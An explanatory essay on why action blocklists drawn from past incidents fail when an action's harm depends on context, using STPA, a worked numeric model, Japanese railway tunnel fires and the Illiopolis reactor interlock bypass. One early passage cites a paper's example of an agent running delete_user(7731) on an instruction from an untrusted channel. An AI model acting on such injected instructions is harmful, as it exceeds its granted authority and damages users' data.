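# Why incident-derived action blocklists fail when an action's harm depends on context

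## Action blocklists and what incident records leave out

An action blocklist, or denylist, is a list of actions that a person, agent or machine may not take under any circumstances. A plant manual may forbid operators to open a certain valve. A coding agent, a program in which a language model runs commands on a computer, may be set to refuse every command that deletes files. Many entries are incident-derived rules, added because the action appeared in the record of a past accident or near miss. Since the action came before the damage, the organisation expects to prevent the damage by forbidding the action. This reasoning is often sound, but it fails when the same action is dangerous in one situation and is the way out of danger in another.

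Computer security also uses blocklists. In its glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a blocklist as a documented list of specific elements that an organisation blocks by policy decision. An older entry, for *blacklist*, covers hosts, email addresses, applications and similar entities "previously determined to be associated with malicious activity". Past association is a fair guide for an email address that sends fraud, because such an address seldom has an honest use, but it is a weaker guide for actions, since most of them do have honest uses.

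An action's effect depends on the state, meaning the relevant facts about the system and its surroundings when the action is taken. For example, in *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a presentation on control software, a train door controller has to track whether the train is moving, whether it is aligned with a platform, whether a person is in the doorway, and whether an emergency requires evacuation. Each variable can also be "unknown". Opening the doors between stations normally puts passengers at risk of falling onto the track. But if the train has stopped and the carriage is full of smoke, opening them is a recovery action, one that brings a system back from danger or failure.

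A state-conditioned rule forbids or permits an action according to the current state. For example, it might require the train's doors to stay shut unless the train has stopped and is either at a platform or needs to be evacuated. If engineers can describe a machine's motion in equations, they can compute a safe set, which is the set of states from which the machine can still avoid harm. Otherwise, someone has to choose which facts the rule depends on and what happens when one of them is unknown.

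An interlock builds such a rule into equipment by physically or electronically preventing an action unless a measured condition holds. Electropedia's *interlocks* entry, part of an international vocabulary of electrical engineering, describes the simplest kind as one channel of sensors, logic and a switching device such as a relay. A double-channel interlock has two such channels, and either can prevent the unsafe condition alone. The second channel protects against a failure to block but not against a wrong block, and it adds another component that can cause a wrong block.

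People also use bypasses, which are authorised or unauthorised ways of taking an action despite the interlock or rule that blocks it. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) quotes a very broad authorised bypass from US aviation law. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from any rule in the same part of the regulations, as far as the emergency requires.

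Any rule about actions can overblock, stopping actions that would have been harmless or useful, or underblock, letting harmful ones through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless or useful actions that the rule stops, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. A blocklist that nobody bypasses stops every instance of a listed action, so for that action its false negative rate is zero and its false positive rate is 100%.

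*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) contrasts harmful text with harmful actions. Disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it, so a filter that reads only the output can in principle learn to catch it. The harm of a deletion or a payment depends on how much authority the action exercises, how much the user granted, and whether the instruction came from the user at all. The paper's example is the command delete_user(7731), which was harmful because the task was a quality-assurance demonstration, which could not authorise a deletion, and because the instruction came through an untrusted channel. An administrator closing an account at the customer's request might type the same command. The paper focuses on authority and the origin of instructions more than on physical conditions, but all three are facts about the situation in which an action is taken, and a list of forbidden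 commands doesn't include them.

### What an incident record counts

An investigator who reads twenty accident reports and finds the same action in all of them has learned how often harm involved the action. The case for a ban rests on a different quantity, how often the action does harm. In the notation of probability these are P(action | harm) and P(harm | action), and Bayes' rule connects them:

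P(harm | action) = P(action | harm) × P(harm) / P(action)

The reports supply the first factor on the right. They don't record how often people take the action, so an action that appears in every accident may do harm once in two uses or once in a million. They omit both routine uses and uses that prevented an accident, because no accident followed either kind.

Holbrook and colleagues, writing for NASA, compare learning only from failures to a problem from the Second World War. Analysts had plotted the bullet holes on Allied aircraft that returned from missions. The statistician Abraham Wald reasoned that armour belonged where these aircraft had no holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. The original idea, to put armour where the holes clustered, relied on data only from survivors. A safety department that works from accident reports has data only on failures, and it makes the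 reverse mistake of forbidding what they have in common without checking whether successes share it.

Aviation incident records can leave out many cases in which crews prevented harm. According to the NASA team, analyses of accident data implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, but about 20% of flights have a malfunction that requires the crew to step in, and most of these crews recover smoothly. Reporting schemes are designed to capture accidents, and the pilots and controllers the team interviewed described a cultural barrier to reporting recoveries because they saw adapting to disturbances as part of the job.

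In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, compares crew interventions with accidents. Worldwide, jets made about 629,000 successful flights for each accident between 2007 and 2016. If crews manage a malfunction on 20% of flights, they intervene about 126,000 times per accident. If human error contributes to 80% of accidents, there are about 157,000 interventions for each accident involving human error. The union has an interest in the result, and the figure is best read as a ceiling on accidents prevented, since many malfunctions would have ended harmlessly without intervention. Even if only one intervention in a thousand prevented an accident, prevented accidents would outnumber recorded ones by about 126 to one.

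Some of these uses could be recovered from other data. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) gives the example of an engine failing during takeoff. On a modern jet, this should not cause an accident if the pilot responds correctly and quickly, but a pilot under great pressure may not. Trainers could learn the most from flights on which the pilot did respond in time, but accident files don't include those flights.

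Near-miss reports can add prevented accidents to the record, but they may still omit most of the errors that people correct themselves. In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, Van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004) studied near-miss reporting at a Dutch chemical plant with a good reporting culture. The plant's 200 employees and its contractors filed about two reports a day, under a guarantee against punishment, but very few of the 50 reports the researchers sampled described the reporter's own errors. The researchers then asked the operators on one shift to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days. Twenty-one operators recorded 33 errors that they had made and recovered from, and said they would have reported three of them to the plant's system.

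None of the operators mentioned fear or shame as a reason for not reporting. They wrote that there was nothing to learn, that the reporting system was not meant for such events, or that they had fixed the problem themselves. On average, they judged that the errors, if left uncorrected, could have been as serious as the events normally reported. The study covered only one shift at one plant, and only recoveries from people's own mistakes. But if 30 of 33 recoveries go unreported at a plant that encourages reporting, a low number of reported recoveries elsewhere is poor evidence that recoveries are rare.

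Incident records are still useful. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. The FAA recommends using the reports to identify hazards, but advises against using them to determine distributions or trends. Incident records can establish that an action can cause harm, sometimes from a single case, but not how often it does.

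Public databases of AI incidents capture an even narrower range of events. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, lists among its limitations that the databases depend on media coverage, miss unreported incidents, and overrepresent large companies from the English-speaking world. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise it as a failure of AI, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and find it within scope. Acute, dramatic harm to individual consumers passes these filters most easily. An accident that an action prevented fails the first one, because there is no harm to detect. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes statistical bounds on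 the error from unreported incidents, which widen as the unreported share grows, and concludes that the most direct source for a denominator is the private audit data of the organisations that run the systems.

Even when an incident is recorded, the record often omits the state in which the action occurred. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases lack activity logs, details of the system and information about the tools it used. The paper repeats an example of two accidents with the same autonomous vehicle and similar harm, one after unexpected braking and the other after the vehicle misread a stop sign. A database that sorts incidents by sector and type of harm would group them together. From such records, a rule-writer can name an action or an outcome but has little basis for specifying the conditions under which the action is harmful.

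A ban then makes the shortage permanent, because once nobody takes the forbidden action, nobody can find out when it would have been safe. Denrell and March (2001) named this pattern the "hot stove effect" in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. A learner who avoids whatever once turned out badly will correct a belief that is too favourable, because they keep trying the action, but will never correct one that is too harsh. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who merely choose the suspect option less often.

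*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) reports an experiment that resembles writing a blocklist. Its 101 participants played beekeepers deciding whether to harvest honey from each hive. The bees differed in four features, such as stripes or spots, and were dangerous only when two of the features had a particular combination of values. Harvesting from a friendly hive paid 2 cents, and harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10. One group learned whether each hive was dangerous, including the hives they had avoided, while the other learned only about hives they had harvested. In a later test without feedback, the first group chose correctly on 81.5% of trials and the second on 71.5%. The second group's choices also fitted a one-feature rule better. Many had settled on something like "avoid striped bees" when only striped bees with double wings were dangerous.

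Such a rule is hard to give up because it is much better than having no rule, and nothing that happens afterwards reveals that the correct rule would earn more. Over one round of the 16 varieties, harvesting everything loses 16 cents, a one-feature ban earns 16, and the correct two-feature rule earns 24. However, the group with full information did not earn significantly more on average, partly because a few of its members harvested nearly everything, which lowered their earnings. In computer simulations of the same kind of task, the bias disappeared when the learner got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen cases. So a modest sample of uses would be enough, provided someone chooses it without regard to what the rule allows.

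### Four ways an action can be unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis that does not depend on past accidents. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, map who or what controls each part of the system, ask how each control action could be unsafe, and look for the causes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to the most capable AI systems. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) name four ways in which a control action can be unsafe and describe the list as provably complete. Their running example is an aircraft's autobrake, which applies the wheel brakes automatically after landing.

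| How the action is unsafe | Autobrake example | Constraint that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing it when the system needs it | It does not brake during the landing roll, although armed | Must brake during the landing roll when armed |
| Providing it when that is hazardous | It brakes during a normal takeoff | Must not brake during a normal takeoff |
| Providing it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It brakes too late after touchdown | Must brake within a set time after touchdown |
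| Providing it for the wrong duration | It stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Must not stop before taxi speed |

Suppose an autobrake engages during takeoff and the aircraft runs off the runway. A blocklist entry based on that accident would forbid the autobrake from engaging. This would remove the hazard during takeoff but create a new one on every landing. No engineer would write this rule, because everyone knows that aircraft need to brake when they land.

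The same mistake is easier to make when the action is rarely needed. The handbook also considers the crew's ability to switch off the brake control unit. Switching it off is hazardous when the brakes are working normally and the aircraft needs their anti-skid function, but so is leaving it on when the brakes behave abnormally. An airline that had just had a skid might well forbid crews to switch the unit off, and years could pass before a crew needed to.

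Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to describe an unsafe action by its result. For example, "The autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" is a correct entry, but "The autobrake brakes, resulting in a collision" is not, because it omits the context that made braking unsafe, and nobody can derive a requirement without that context. Incident records usually take the incorrect form, pairing an action with an outcome.

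They also argue that if an action were always unsafe, engineers would never have put it into the design. For purpose-built equipment, this is a strong reason to expect that any blocklisted action is useful in some state. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose tool such as a command line, which accepts thousands of commands that nobody selected for the task, some of which a given agent may never need. STPA is also a worst-case method. It identifies the hazards of acting and of failing to act, but not how often each arises or how severe its consequences are, and both are needed to choose between a ban and an alternative.

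### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Operators take a certain action 10,000 times a year. In 9,600 cases the use is routine and worth 0.01, in whatever unit the organisation uses for both benefit and harm. In 300 cases it is a recovery, worth 10 more than the next best thing the operator could have done. In the remaining 100 cases the system is in a hazardous state; 80 of these uses turn out harmless by luck and count for nothing, and 20 cause an accident that costs 50. Let B be the value that a ban would lose and H the harm it would prevent:

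B = 9,600 × 0.01 + 300 × 10 = 3,096

H = 20 × 50 = 1,000

The year's accident file holds 20 reports, and the action appears in all of them. An analyst can calculate the action's harm, H, from the file, but the file contains no information about its benefit, B. Recoveries make up 3% of all uses and account for 97% of B. With no rule, the action yields B − H = 2,096 a year, compared with 0 under a ban that everyone obeys.

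A state-conditioned rule lies between always allowing the action and always blocking it. Let s be the share of hazardous uses it catches and f the share of other uses it wrongly blocks. If the wrong blocks are spread evenly across those other uses, the rule yields (1 − f)B − (1 − s)H. With s = 90% and f = 5%, that is about 2,841, which is better than either alternative. If the rule works by asking a person for approval, s depends on how often that person refuses hazardous requests, and if they approve everything, the rule blocks nothing.

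However, the rule may wrongly block recoveries more often than routine uses. Recoveries take place when something has already gone wrong, with readings out of range and equipment in unusual positions, and such states can look much like hazardous ones. Suppose the rule still blocks 5% of routine uses but 40% of recoveries. The yield drops to about 1,791, which is worse than having no rule. Yet the overall false positive rate rises only from 5% to about 6%, because recoveries are so few. A developer who tests a rule on ordinary traffic and reports one figure for overblocking could miss the change.

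Now let there be 50 recoveries a year instead of 300, with everything else the same. B falls to 596.

| Policy | Yield with 300 recoveries | Yield with 50 recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2,096 | −404 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| State-conditioned rule, s = 90%, f = 5% | 2,841 | 466 |
| Same rule, but blocking 40% of recoveries | 1,791 | 291 |

With few recoveries the ban does better than no rule, and an organisation that imposed it after the accidents would have been right to do so. In general a ban beats no rule when H > B. A state-conditioned rule beats a ban when

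(1 − f)B > (1 − s)H

and it beats having no rule when sH > fB. With 50 recoveries and f = 5%, the left side of the displayed inequality is about 566, so the ban comes out ahead once s falls below about 43%. A rule that misses 60% of the hazardous uses, perhaps because the sensor it needs does not exist, is then worse than forbidding the action outright.

Medical statisticians make the same three-way comparison when they judge a diagnostic test. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, ask whether acting on a test does more good than treating every patient or treating none. The answer depends on a threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which treatment is worthwhile. In their example, doctors decide whether to biopsy men with a raised result on a prostate screening test. A doctor who would do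 up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. For a doctor whose threshold is below 2 or 3%, a biopsy for all of these men is better than relying on the paper's prediction model. Similarly, a ban is better when missed hazards do a lot of harm and wrong blocks do little.

With 300 recoveries, blocking the invented action is also worthwhile only above a threshold, when the probability of a hazardous state exceeds about 3%, because a use in a hazardous state causes an average harm of 10 and any other use has an average benefit of about 0.31. Only 1% of uses are hazardous, so banning all of them does more harm than good. With 50 recoveries, the threshold falls to about 0.6%, and the ban becomes worthwhile. Both thresholds are based on averages over mostly routine work. The threshold is 50% for an operator already in difficulty whose next action will either be a recovery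 worth 10 or fall in a hazardous state with an expected harm of 10.

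## Japanese railways, 1951 to 1972: rules written after each disaster

In 1951, a train burned at Sakuragicho station and 106 people died. Passengers could not open the doors, so Japanese National Railways (JNR), the state railway, fitted emergency door handles. In 1962, after a collision at Mikawashima in Tokyo, passengers used such handles to climb down onto a track, where another train hit them. JNR then ordered trains to stop at once after any accident. In 1972, a burning train stopped deep inside the Hokuriku Tunnel, and 30 people died. JNR changed its manual again to have burning trains leave a tunnel before stopping.

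Each measure suited the state that had just cost lives, and did harm or failed in a different one.

| Measure | State it suited | State in which it did harm or failed | Fact that separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers can open the doors (after 1951) | The train is on fire and the crew cannot open the doors | Trains are still running on the next track | Whether other traffic has stopped |
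| Stop at once after an accident (after 1962) | Other trains could hit the wreck or people on the track | The train itself is on fire in a long tunnel | Whether the train can still reach open air |
| Drive a burning train out of the tunnel (after 1972) | The train can move | The train cannot move and smoke is filling it | Whether the train can move |

### From Sakuragicho to Mikawashima

The train at Sakuragicho caught fire from sparks when it touched a sagging overhead wire. Nakao explains that short circuits kept the crew from opening the doors and that the window design left no room to climb out (*Multiple train collision at Mikawashima*, part of a Japanese database of engineering failures). Yoshida (吉田, 2016) adds that a circuit breaker failed to trip, so current kept flowing for about five minutes (*国有鉄道時代における鉄道事故の研究*, a doctoral thesis on JNR's accidents). JNR added door handles and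 changed the windows, and it also installed breakers that would cut the power reliably.

The Mikawashima accident of 3 May 1962 began when a freight train passed a red signal. A safety siding kept it off the main line, but it derailed and blocked the outbound passenger track. Ten seconds later an outbound passenger train hit it at 40 km/h, and two carriages came to rest across the inbound track. So far the accident had injured 25 people and killed nobody. Passengers then opened the doors, without instructions from the crew, and walked along the inbound track towards the station. Almost six minutes after the first collision, an inbound train hit them and the derailed carriages. The accident killed 160 people, many of them passengers who had been walking on the track.

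The passengers could not know whether inbound traffic had stopped. Two signal operators were 100 metres away, but they were busy confirming what had happened and reporting it to their manager. Nakao judges that the stationmaster had time to hold the inbound train. The handles were therefore one of several causes, and the inbound train would have struck the derailed carriages even if everyone had stayed inside.

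JNR responded by installing automatic brakes that act when a train passes a red signal, and radios linking drivers to a control centre. It also replaced a policy of not stopping trains unless absolutely necessary with one to "stop trains as soon as an accident happens regardless of its scale".

An order to stop is also a ban on going on. A manual may word it as something the driver must do, but it puts continuing to run on a blocklist. On an ordinary stretch of line, this usually costs a delay. In a long tunnel, continuing to run may be the recovery action. (Robotaxis face a similar choice between stopping and moving.)

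### Two fires in the Hokuriku Tunnel

The Hokuriku Tunnel, on the main line along the Sea of Japan coast, is 13.87 km long. On the morning of 6 December 1969, the sleeper express *Nihonkai* was 4 to 5 km from the exit when its generator car caught fire. Hisamune and Nakayama (2015), in *The study of evacuation of trains in case of fire*, reconstructed the event, mainly from newspapers. The manual required the driver to stop immediately. He judged that stopping in the tunnel would hamper evacuation and firefighting, so he kept going. Meanwhile, the crew used extinguishers to slow the fire and moved passengers out of the two nearest carriages. About five minutes later, the train stopped 300 metres beyond the exit, where firefighters put out the fire. None of the roughly 500 people on board was injured.

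According to Hisamune and Nakayama, JNR punished the driver for breaking the rule and withdrew the punishment after investigating the 1972 fire. Their academic study of the two fires cites no document for either decision. They also report that the fire service told JNR to revise its evacuation plans for the tunnel, but that JNR did not take adequate measures or examine why the *Nihonkai* fire had ended well.

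Three years later, at 1:13 a.m. on 6 November 1972, the driver of the express *Kitaguni* followed the rule and stopped 5.3 km into the tunnel with about 760 passengers on board. A fire had broken out in the dining car, the eleventh of 15 carriages. The crew failed to put it out and decided to uncouple the dining car. They detached the carriages behind it, but smoke and heat drove them back from the coupling at its front.

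At 1:52 the power failed. Yoshida explains that the fire had softened a plastic gutter on the tunnel roof, which sagged onto the overhead line and tripped a breaker. A crew member telephoned to ask for the power back, but the controllers refused for fear of electrocuting someone. Yoshida suspects they refused because they remembered Sakuragicho, where the current had stayed on. If so, cutting the power, which was a sensible precaution in 1951, helped to trap a train in 1972 because its locomotive ran on electricity.

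Smoke filled the tunnel and hindered rescuers for hours. Carbon monoxide and other toxic gases overcame the 30 people who died, all of whom had been in the front part of the train. That part held 663 passengers and only four railway staff, while nine staff were with the 98 passengers at the rear.

The *Kitaguni* probably could have driven out of the tunnel. The exit ahead was 8.6 km away, less than nine minutes at its earlier speed of 60 km/h, and the power stayed on for 39 minutes after the train stopped. The comparison with the *Nihonkai* is imperfect, though, because that train had about half as far to go and its fire was in a generator car near the front, while the *Kitaguni*'s was in a dining car with passengers on both sides.

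### How the exception disappeared

Accounts of the stop rule differ. Nakao's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel* describes a manual that required an emergency stop regardless of the tunnel's length, and his study of Mikawashima traces this to the policy adopted after that collision. Yoshida gives the wording of a 1972 procedure with instructions to stop a burning train immediately and to avoid tunnels and bridges as far as possible. Evidence at the criminal trial, including testimony from JNR managers, indicated that training had firmly established the first instruction. The second had been written for short tunnels or fires near an exit. The written procedure therefore took some account of the train's surroundings, but it did not cover the middle of a long tunnel, and drivers had learned simply to stop.

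Yoshida also suggests a different origin for this training. In 1967, a fire in the dining car of an express on the Tokaido main line killed two of the car's staff, and JNR afterwards introduced emergency stops for train fires. Mikawashima may have led to the general policy and the 1967 fire to the specific drill, but neither Yoshida nor Nakao provides a document that settles this. The direct link between Mikawashima and Hokuriku is therefore Nakao's interpretation. On either account, the rule that the *Kitaguni*'s driver obeyed came from an earlier accident that did not happen in a long tunnel.

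People who wrote rules in response to the latest disaster also overlooked older ones. In 1947, the crew of a burning train on a private railway stopped it inside the 3.4 km Ikoma Tunnel near Osaka. Many passengers fled towards the nearer exit, which was downwind, and 28 people died. In 1962, anyone writing a general order to stop could have found this case. Nakao describes a precedent for Mikawashima too, a similar multiple collision at Tsuchiura in 1943. It received little attention because of the war, and Nakao thinks that acting on it might have prevented the deaths at Mikawashima.

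The order to stop did help with another train on the night of the *Kitaguni* fire. The crew's warning equipment turned a signal red, and an oncoming express, *Tateyama 3*, halted about 2 km from the fire. When the signal cleared, the express crept forward at 5 km/h until the driver saw people on the track. He stopped, took about 250 of them aboard and reversed out of the tunnel. At Mikawashima, nobody had halted the inbound train. The single instruction to "stop trains" covered the burning train as well as the traffic around the accident, although stopping was right only for the traffic.

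### The later rule in the 2011 Hokkaido fire

JNR now instructed crews to take a burning train out of the tunnel before stopping, if it could still run. In 1988, a diesel train with 82 passengers caught fire in the 13.5 km Shin-Shimizu Tunnel. It continued through that tunnel and another of 3.1 km before stopping, and everyone escaped unhurt. Yoshida regards this as the lesson of Hokuriku put into practice.

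The rule of driving a burning train out of a tunnel also has exceptions. In 1956, the crew of a burning train on a mountain line deliberately stopped in a 180-metre tunnel because passengers getting out beyond it might have fallen into a ravine. In 2003, the rule conflicted with another that required an emergency stop when a warning lamp in the driver's cab went out. The driver stopped, not knowing that a passenger had started a fire, and the train halted in a 2.6 km tunnel and filled with smoke. The passengers got off for a time, then reboarded, and the train continued to the next station.

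On 27 May 2011, a fire tested the rule on a train that could not move. A diesel express was crossing the mountains of Hokkaido when the conductor felt violent shaking and asked the driver to stop. It stopped in a 685-metre tunnel. Parts had fallen from its transmission, an axle had derailed, and debris had punctured a fuel tank in the last carriage. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident investigation report* (2013), an English summary of the official inquiry, confirms that the driver tried to move the train out and failed. All 248 passengers and four crew walked out. The fire injured 78 passengers and the conductor, none seriously.

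The full report, the Japan Transport Safety Board's *鉄道事故調査報告書* (2013), includes a log of the radio traffic:

- At 22:01, about six minutes after the train stopped, a controller told the driver to restart at once and leave the tunnel.
- At 22:05, the conductor reported that the train had no traction because the gear that sets its direction would not engage.
- At 22:07, the conductor proposed taking the passengers out on foot. The controller told him to wait before opening the doors, because more smoke might come in.
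- At 22:10, the conductor reported that the smoke was too thick to breathe.
- At 22:34, an off-duty employee on the train reported that passengers were getting off.

The company's rules required the crew of a burning train that could not restart to report this and evacuate the passengers. But officially there was no fire, so the rule did not apply. Mass Transit's *Sapporo* (2011), a news report published four days later, found that the manual required staff to see a fire before acting on it. Smoke hid the flames, and at about 22:30 the employee told the controllers that there was no fire. The company confirmed one only at 0:02, after hearing from the police. According to Mass Transit, other companies in the JR group, which succeeded JNR, had no such requirement.

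A cabin attendant and several passengers noticed flames beside the last carriage, and another off-duty employee walked back along the track and found flames beneath it, but had no means of reporting them. In the cab, the fire light flickered on and off while the driver's radio was failing. A rule that depends on circumstances works only if the person applying it knows the relevant facts. This rule also depended on whether anyone could see flames, which hardly mattered to the decision. Smoke was filling a train that could not move, so the passengers had to get out unless the air outside was worse.

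The train's equipment and manuals also fit the rule poorly. If a heat sensor above an engine melted, it put the transmission into neutral and stopped the engine. This makes it harder to drive out of a tunnel, whether or not it was what immobilised the train on this occasion. In *Human Behavior of Fire Accidents in the Railway Tunnel* (2012), which draws largely on newspaper reports, Hisamune and Fukushi counted eight evacuation manuals and found contradictions between the drivers' and conductors' versions. They concluded that many crews did not know the drive-out rule well. The Japan Transport Safety Board also found differences between manuals. Some had the crew evacuate passengers and report it, but another required them to ask the controllers for instructions during long stops between stations.

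### Accidents that never became famous

Each of these measures may have saved lives in accidents that nobody remembers. If such cases were common, a few disasters would be weak evidence that the measures were mistakes.

The evidence for the door handles and the order to stop comes from individual cases. In 2011, several passengers opened a door of the third carriage themselves and began to leave while the controllers' instruction was still to wait. According to Mass Transit, investigators believed that casualties could have been much worse if the evacuation had not begun until the company confirmed the fire. The passengers also stepped onto a single-track line where the signalling reserved each section for one train, so they did not face the danger that had killed people at Mikawashima. The halting of *Tateyama 3* is one such case for the order to stop. Hisamune and Fukushi note that Japanese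 railways still suspend traffic in both directions after an accident to prevent a second one, but they do not say how many collisions this has prevented.

The evidence for driving out is better. Yoshida lists 35 of the main fires in Japanese railway tunnels from 1935 to 2015. In seven, the train left the tunnel or reached the next station, and the only casualty was the passenger who started the 2003 fire. In 15, people had to escape through the tunnel on foot, and all 15 fires caused injuries or deaths. This contrast overstates the benefit of driving out, because a severe fire is more likely to disable a train, as the 2011 fire may have done, and because the list probably omits many minor fires.

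Five of the seven successful escapes took place before the *Kitaguni* fire, two of them in the same Hokuriku Tunnel. In another, in 1961, the crew stopped in a 4.3 km tunnel in Hokkaido, moved the passengers forward, uncoupled the burning rear carriage and drove away 17 minutes after stopping. The *Kitaguni*'s crew tried much the same thing, but their burning carriage was in the middle of the train. JNR therefore had some evidence before 1972 that driving out could work, and that whether to uncouple carriages beforehand depended on where the fire was.

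## Interlocks that blocked a needed action: a chemical reactor and a landing aircraft

The driver of the *Nihonkai* could break the stop rule because it existed only on paper. An interlock is meant to remove that choice. If its condition is wrong, the person at the controls either cannot take a needed action or has to work around the interlock. At Warsaw in 1993, an interlock delayed the braking of an airliner on a wet runway, and the crew could not override it. At a plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, the owner realised that an interlock would block an emergency procedure and added a bypass. In 2004 an operator used the bypass on the wrong reactor, and five workers died.

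### The bottom valve at Illiopolis

The plant made polyvinyl chloride (PVC) by heating liquefied vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical that causes cancer, in pressurised reactors. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the accident and described how the reactors worked in *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007). Each reactor had a valve at the bottom, from which the contents could go through a transfer valve to another vessel or through a drain valve to the floor drains.

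When a batch was finished, an operator on the upper level vented the pressure. A second operator, called the blaster operator, then opened the bottom and transfer valves on the lower level to send the batch to a stripper, a tank for removing leftover vinyl chloride. The blaster operator then washed the empty reactor and opened the bottom and drain valves to let the water out. The reactor was not under pressure during the transfer or the draining, so an interlock held the bottom valve shut whenever the pressure exceeded 10 pounds per square inch (psi).

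In an emergency, however, operators might need to open the valve at high pressure. The reaction gives off heat, and if the reactor cannot shed it, the pressure rises until a relief device vents the contents into the atmosphere. Under the emergency procedure, operators were to cool the reactor, add an inhibitor to slow the reaction, and vent some pressure by hand. If these steps failed, they were to open the bottom and transfer valves to connect the reactor to an empty one. Borden Chemical, which owned the plant when the procedure was written, reasoned that this would mix in the inhibitor, improve cooling and provide extra volume, keeping the pressure below the relief setting and avoiding a release that the plant would have to report to regulators.

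The interlock blocked this emergency transfer, so Borden added a bypass by putting quick-connect fittings on the air hoses that drove the valve. An operator could unplug the valve from its controller and plug in an emergency hose that opened it directly. The procedure required a supervisor to authorise this but not to watch it, and nothing physically prevented anyone from using the hose at other times.

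On the night of 23 April 2004, the blaster operator was cleaning reactor D306. The CSB concluded that he probably went by mistake to D310, which was in the same position in another group of four reactors. D310 was mid-batch, at about 70 psi. When its bottom valve would not open, he may have thought the valve was faulty, and he used the emergency hose. He died in the accident, so this account rests on interviews with survivors and the state of the equipment. Investigators found D310 empty, its bottom and drain valves open, and the emergency hose connected.

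About 15,000 pounds (6.8 tonnes) of vinyl chloride escaped into the building. The operators upstairs saw the pressure falling but did not know that anyone had used the bypass. They probably assumed a malfunction, and they stayed to vent the reactor. The vapour exploded within about five minutes.

The reactors and their control panels had clear labels, and lamps on each panel showed whether the bottom and drain valves were open. But nothing on the lower level showed whether a reactor was running. Operators there did not normally carry radios, so they had to climb the stairs to check. They also could not tell a valve held shut by the interlock from a broken one. Formosa Plastics, which bought the plant in 2002, had abolished the post of group leader, an experienced worker in each area who knew when a bypass was appropriate. That left one shift supervisor for the whole plant.

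### Twelve years of warnings

A 1992 hazard study for Borden had examined the emergency transfer. It recommended that supervisors approve and witness every interlock bypass in person, and that Borden replace the emergency hose with a system requiring a supervisor's key. Borden adopted neither recommendation. In 1999, a second study considered an earlier incident in which someone had transferred the contents of a running reactor by mistake. The study team recognised that a repeat could cause a fire and injuries, but judged the interlock, procedures and training sufficient protection.

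In June 2003, an operator at Formosa's Baton Rouge plant went to the wrong reactor and drained it, releasing about 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride, which did not ignite. Managers at Illiopolis heard about the accident but took no action. They considered the two plants too different because Baton Rouge had no interlock on the valve.

In February 2004, an operator at Illiopolis used the emergency hose without permission and sent the contents of a running reactor to a stripper tank. The tank's pressure rose too high, and vinyl chloride escaped through its vent. The plant retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but had not agreed on a design when the deadline passed, and the explosion happened three weeks later.

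These warnings complicate the case against incident-derived rules. A rule based on the February incident, such as locking up the hose, would probably have prevented the explosion. The plant had documented its incidents well but failed to act on them. However, a lock would have restricted who could open the valve under pressure without changing the condition that made the hose necessary.

### Why pressure was the wrong condition

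The CSB focused on how easily anyone could use the bypass. It did not assess whether pressure was the right condition for the interlock, so the following argument is an analysis of the CSB's evidence, not a CSB finding.

Pressure was a good condition for routine work because it distinguished a finished batch from one that was still reacting. But it was high in both an emergency transfer and the accident, so it could not distinguish between them. The difference was that an emergency transfer would send the contents into another closed vessel, while in the accident they poured out through an open drain.

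A rule could let the bottom valve open above 10 psi only if the drain valve is closed. Below 10 psi, the bottom valve could open as before.

| Situation | Pressure | Destination | Should the bottom valve open? | Original interlock | Drain-valve rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of a finished batch | Low | Stripper | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| Draining of wash water | Low | Floor drain | Yes | Allows | Allows |
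| Emergency transfer | High | Empty reactor | Yes | Blocks | Allows |
| Mistake of February 2004 | High | Stripper | No | Blocks | Allows |
| Accident of April 2004 | High | Floor drain | No | Blocks | Blocks if the drain valve is already open |

The new rule would allow the emergency transfer, so the plant would no longer need the emergency hose for it. The panel lamps already showed the drain valve's position, so the rule would not need an entirely new kind of information.

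The CSB does not state which valve the operator opened first, so it is unclear whether the rule would have stopped the April accident. If he opened the drain valve first, the rule would have kept the bottom valve shut. If he opened the bottom valve first, the rule would have let him, and opening the drain valve would then have released the contents. The drain valve therefore needs a matching interlock that keeps it shut while the bottom valve is open and the reactor is under pressure.

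Even with both interlocks, the rule would not have stopped the February transfer, because the contents did go to a closed vessel, although it could not take them. The rule would have made that mistake easier. The original interlock kept the valve shut, and the operator had to fetch a hose to bypass it. Under the drain-valve rule, the ordinary switch would have opened the valve.

A third condition could deal with this by letting the valve open above 10 psi only if the line leads to an empty reactor. The control system would then need extra sensors to detect which valves along the line were open and whether the receiving reactor was empty. Any of these sensors could fail during an emergency and block the transfer again, which would be a reason to put the hose back.

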